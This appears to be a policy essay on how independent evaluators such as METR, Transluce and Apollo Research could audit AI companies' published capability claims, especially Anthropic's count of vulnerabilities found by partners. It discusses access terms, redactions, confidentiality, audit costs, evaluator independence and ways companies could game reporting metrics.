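Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety work and making models more capable. It did so midway through the recent assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion on that check. A company could likewise drop a check from an audit of its vulnerability count, perhaps the one it found most awkward. METR at least disclosed the change, and any agreement on auditing counts should give the evaluator the right to disclose such changes.

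Even with access, METR disagrees with some of what Anthropic publishes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined claims Anthropic made in August, using a private version of the report and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

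METR's review of a company survey is the closest precedent for checking the 129,000 figure. In February, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of its junior researchers. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence because of its size, the lack of detail in its questions and the way Anthropic framed them. An evaluator could examine the questionnaire that Anthropic sent to its Glasswing partners in the same way.

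### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

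The terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks | 6 weeks | 4 months |
| Redactions | Anthropic may redact any non-public information | OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
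| Can the evaluator explain how redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another restriction | Anthropic cancelled one check | No published results on internal-only models | No information from staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Transluce has secured two rights that would help with checking counts. It can publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It will also give the full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body besides the company's managers will see the evidence.

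The restriction on what Apollo can publish from staff conversations could be a serious problem for an audit of counts. An engineer might tell an evaluator that half of a model's reports were useless, and the evaluator could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it or other evidence showed the same thing. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim.

Goodfire is less clearly independent. It studies how AI models work internally, and its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned down the idea.

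### The White House timetable

The US government is also pushing companies to bring in outside auditors. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (3 December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before those standards exist.

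Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch its own mistakes. In financial reporting, they include the steps that turn sales records into a published total. If the January standards treated capability claims the same way, auditors could check how Anthropic collects and adds up its partners' answers, but nothing announced so far suggests that the standards will do so.

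### Who can see the partners' data

None of these arrangements appears to cover partner data. METR studied the pace of Anthropic's AI research. The assessments at OpenAI concern the behaviour of its models and the systems that monitor them. None of the scopes Mowshowitz quotes mentions findings by customers or partners.

Part of this gap would be easy to close. Anthropic presumably holds the survey answers, the usage records and its correspondence with partners. If Anthropic agreed to add these to the evaluation's scope, an evaluator with employee-like access could check them all without contacting any partners.

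The findings are in the partners' bug-tracking systems, and an agreement between Anthropic and METR gives METR no right to see those. Anthropic could give free credits only to partners that keep a list of their findings, including rejected ones, and let an evaluator check a sample. It already requires partners to meet its security standards before they get access. Some partners would probably refuse the extra condition, especially those that pay for their own tokens.

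### Security and partner confidentiality

Revealing unpatched flaws would help attackers, but most of the proposed minimum is definitions and totals they couldn't use. One exception is the number of unpatched flaws at each partner, which would show attackers where to look. Reporting only combined totals across partners would avoid this.

Evaluators can also use a random sample when the details must stay secret, provided that they publish only the verdicts. Under STREAM, developers may similarly leave sensitive details out of a public report if they show them to an independent third party and include a statement from that party. In a post that AISI summarises, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for "selective disclosure", recommending that evaluators be as open as possible about their purpose and methods while withholding details such as cybersecurity datasets.

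Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with than secrecy about vulnerabilities, because it doesn't end once they are patched. Developers are most likely to withhold details of effort, since the number of runs and the design of the harness could help a competitor. A developer could still publish a range, such as $1 million to $3 million spent on tokens, which would be enough to tell a cheap search from an expensive one.

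A bank might not want anyone to know how many flaws it found, or even that it took part. But evaluators could still require the response rate, the survey questions and the spread of the answers without requiring names. The spread could be very informative. If a single partner had found 60,000 of the 129,000 vulnerabilities, for example, the total would be a poor guide to what the model did for everyone else.

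Finding duplicates across partners is harder, because someone has to compare their lists. The partners could hash the names of the faulty functions using a secret key they share, then give only the hashes to an evaluator who doesn't have the key. Without a key, hashing wouldn't keep the names secret for open-source code, because anyone could hash every function in a library and look for matches. The evaluator would find only likely duplicates, since one function can contain two flaws.

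For private code, a partner could ask the firm that already audits its security to check the sample of findings. The evaluator would choose the sample at random and give the firm instructions. The evaluator should also publish the share of partners that refused to take part, just as survey researchers should publish their response rates.

### Cost

Checking a random sample of findings would be relatively cheap. If each finding took four hours to check at $250 an hour, a sample of 300 would take 1,200 hours and cost $300,000, or 0.3% of the $100 million in credits that Anthropic committed to Glasswing. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came to roughly 1,100 hours, so a nonprofit can manage a project of this size. The cost would be higher if the findings were spread across many partners, each with its own lawyers and security rules.

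The comparison with an earlier model takes the most work, because someone has to repeat the search. Repeating all of Glasswing would be impractical, but a developer could choose 20 code repositories at random before the search begins, keep a copy of their unrepaired code and run both models on it. The result would be rougher, but probably good enough to tell a twofold improvement from a tenfold one.

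Volunteer maintainers, who already struggle to keep up with reports, shouldn't have to do any of this work.

How much evaluators check should also depend on how the company uses the number. A small company that mentions 200 bugs in a blog post needs to give little more than its counting rule and the stage at which it counted them. When a developer uses a count to argue that a model is too dangerous to release, or to persuade a government, requiring the full list seems reasonable.

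### Evaluators' dependence on AI companies

According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts access and free tokens from AI companies but doesn't accept payment for its assessments. Unlike most evaluators, METR can afford to refuse their money. It reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

Donations can also create conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) complains that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In Bak-Coleman's view, AEF-1's employment check also misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Pending offers are a real risk. One member of METR's team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's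 work, which by Bak-Coleman's account is more than AEF-1 requires.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund set up through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate organisation to accredit and fund evaluators. A fund that let each company choose its own evaluator would lack the random assignment of auditors used in the Gujarat pollution-audit experiment.

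Money doesn't remove evaluators' dependence on companies for future access. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't prevent companies from using access as leverage. A company could reduce the pressure on evaluators by granting access for several years at a time, or by letting someone else choose the next evaluator, but a law requiring access would do more.

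Requirements that leave little to the evaluator's discretion are the most reliable when the evaluator depends on the company. Such an evaluator might be generous in deciding whether a doubtful bug is a vulnerability. Misreporting how many partners answered a survey would be much riskier, because another evaluator could check the number against the same records. This is a good reason to start with agreed checks, even though they cover less than a full audit.

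### Gaming the requirements

If a standard rewarded companies for a high true-positive rate, they could raise theirs by discarding uncertain findings. Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate flaws, of which 600 are real. If the company discards the 500 it trusts least, including 150 real flaws, its true-positive rate rises from 60% to 90%, but it reports only 450 real flaws instead of 600. Evaluators could require companies to publish the rate together with the number of real flaws and the total number of candidates, including those discarded, which would show how many findings were dropped to raise the rate.

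A target for patched flaws could be worse, because companies might send maintainers many trivial, easily fixed bugs. The proposed minimum therefore sets no numerical targets. Publishing the counting rule before the search starts would also help, because a company could no longer try several rules and keep the one that gave the largest total.

Of these requirements, the comparison with an earlier model would be the easiest for a company to manipulate. A developer that wants its new model to look good has little reason to find the best prompts and harness for the old one, and nobody could tell from the results whether it had tried. The best remedy is probably to let outsiders set up the older model. AISLE and Semgrep, for instance, sell products that compete with Anthropic's, so they would have a strong reason to make the older model perform well.
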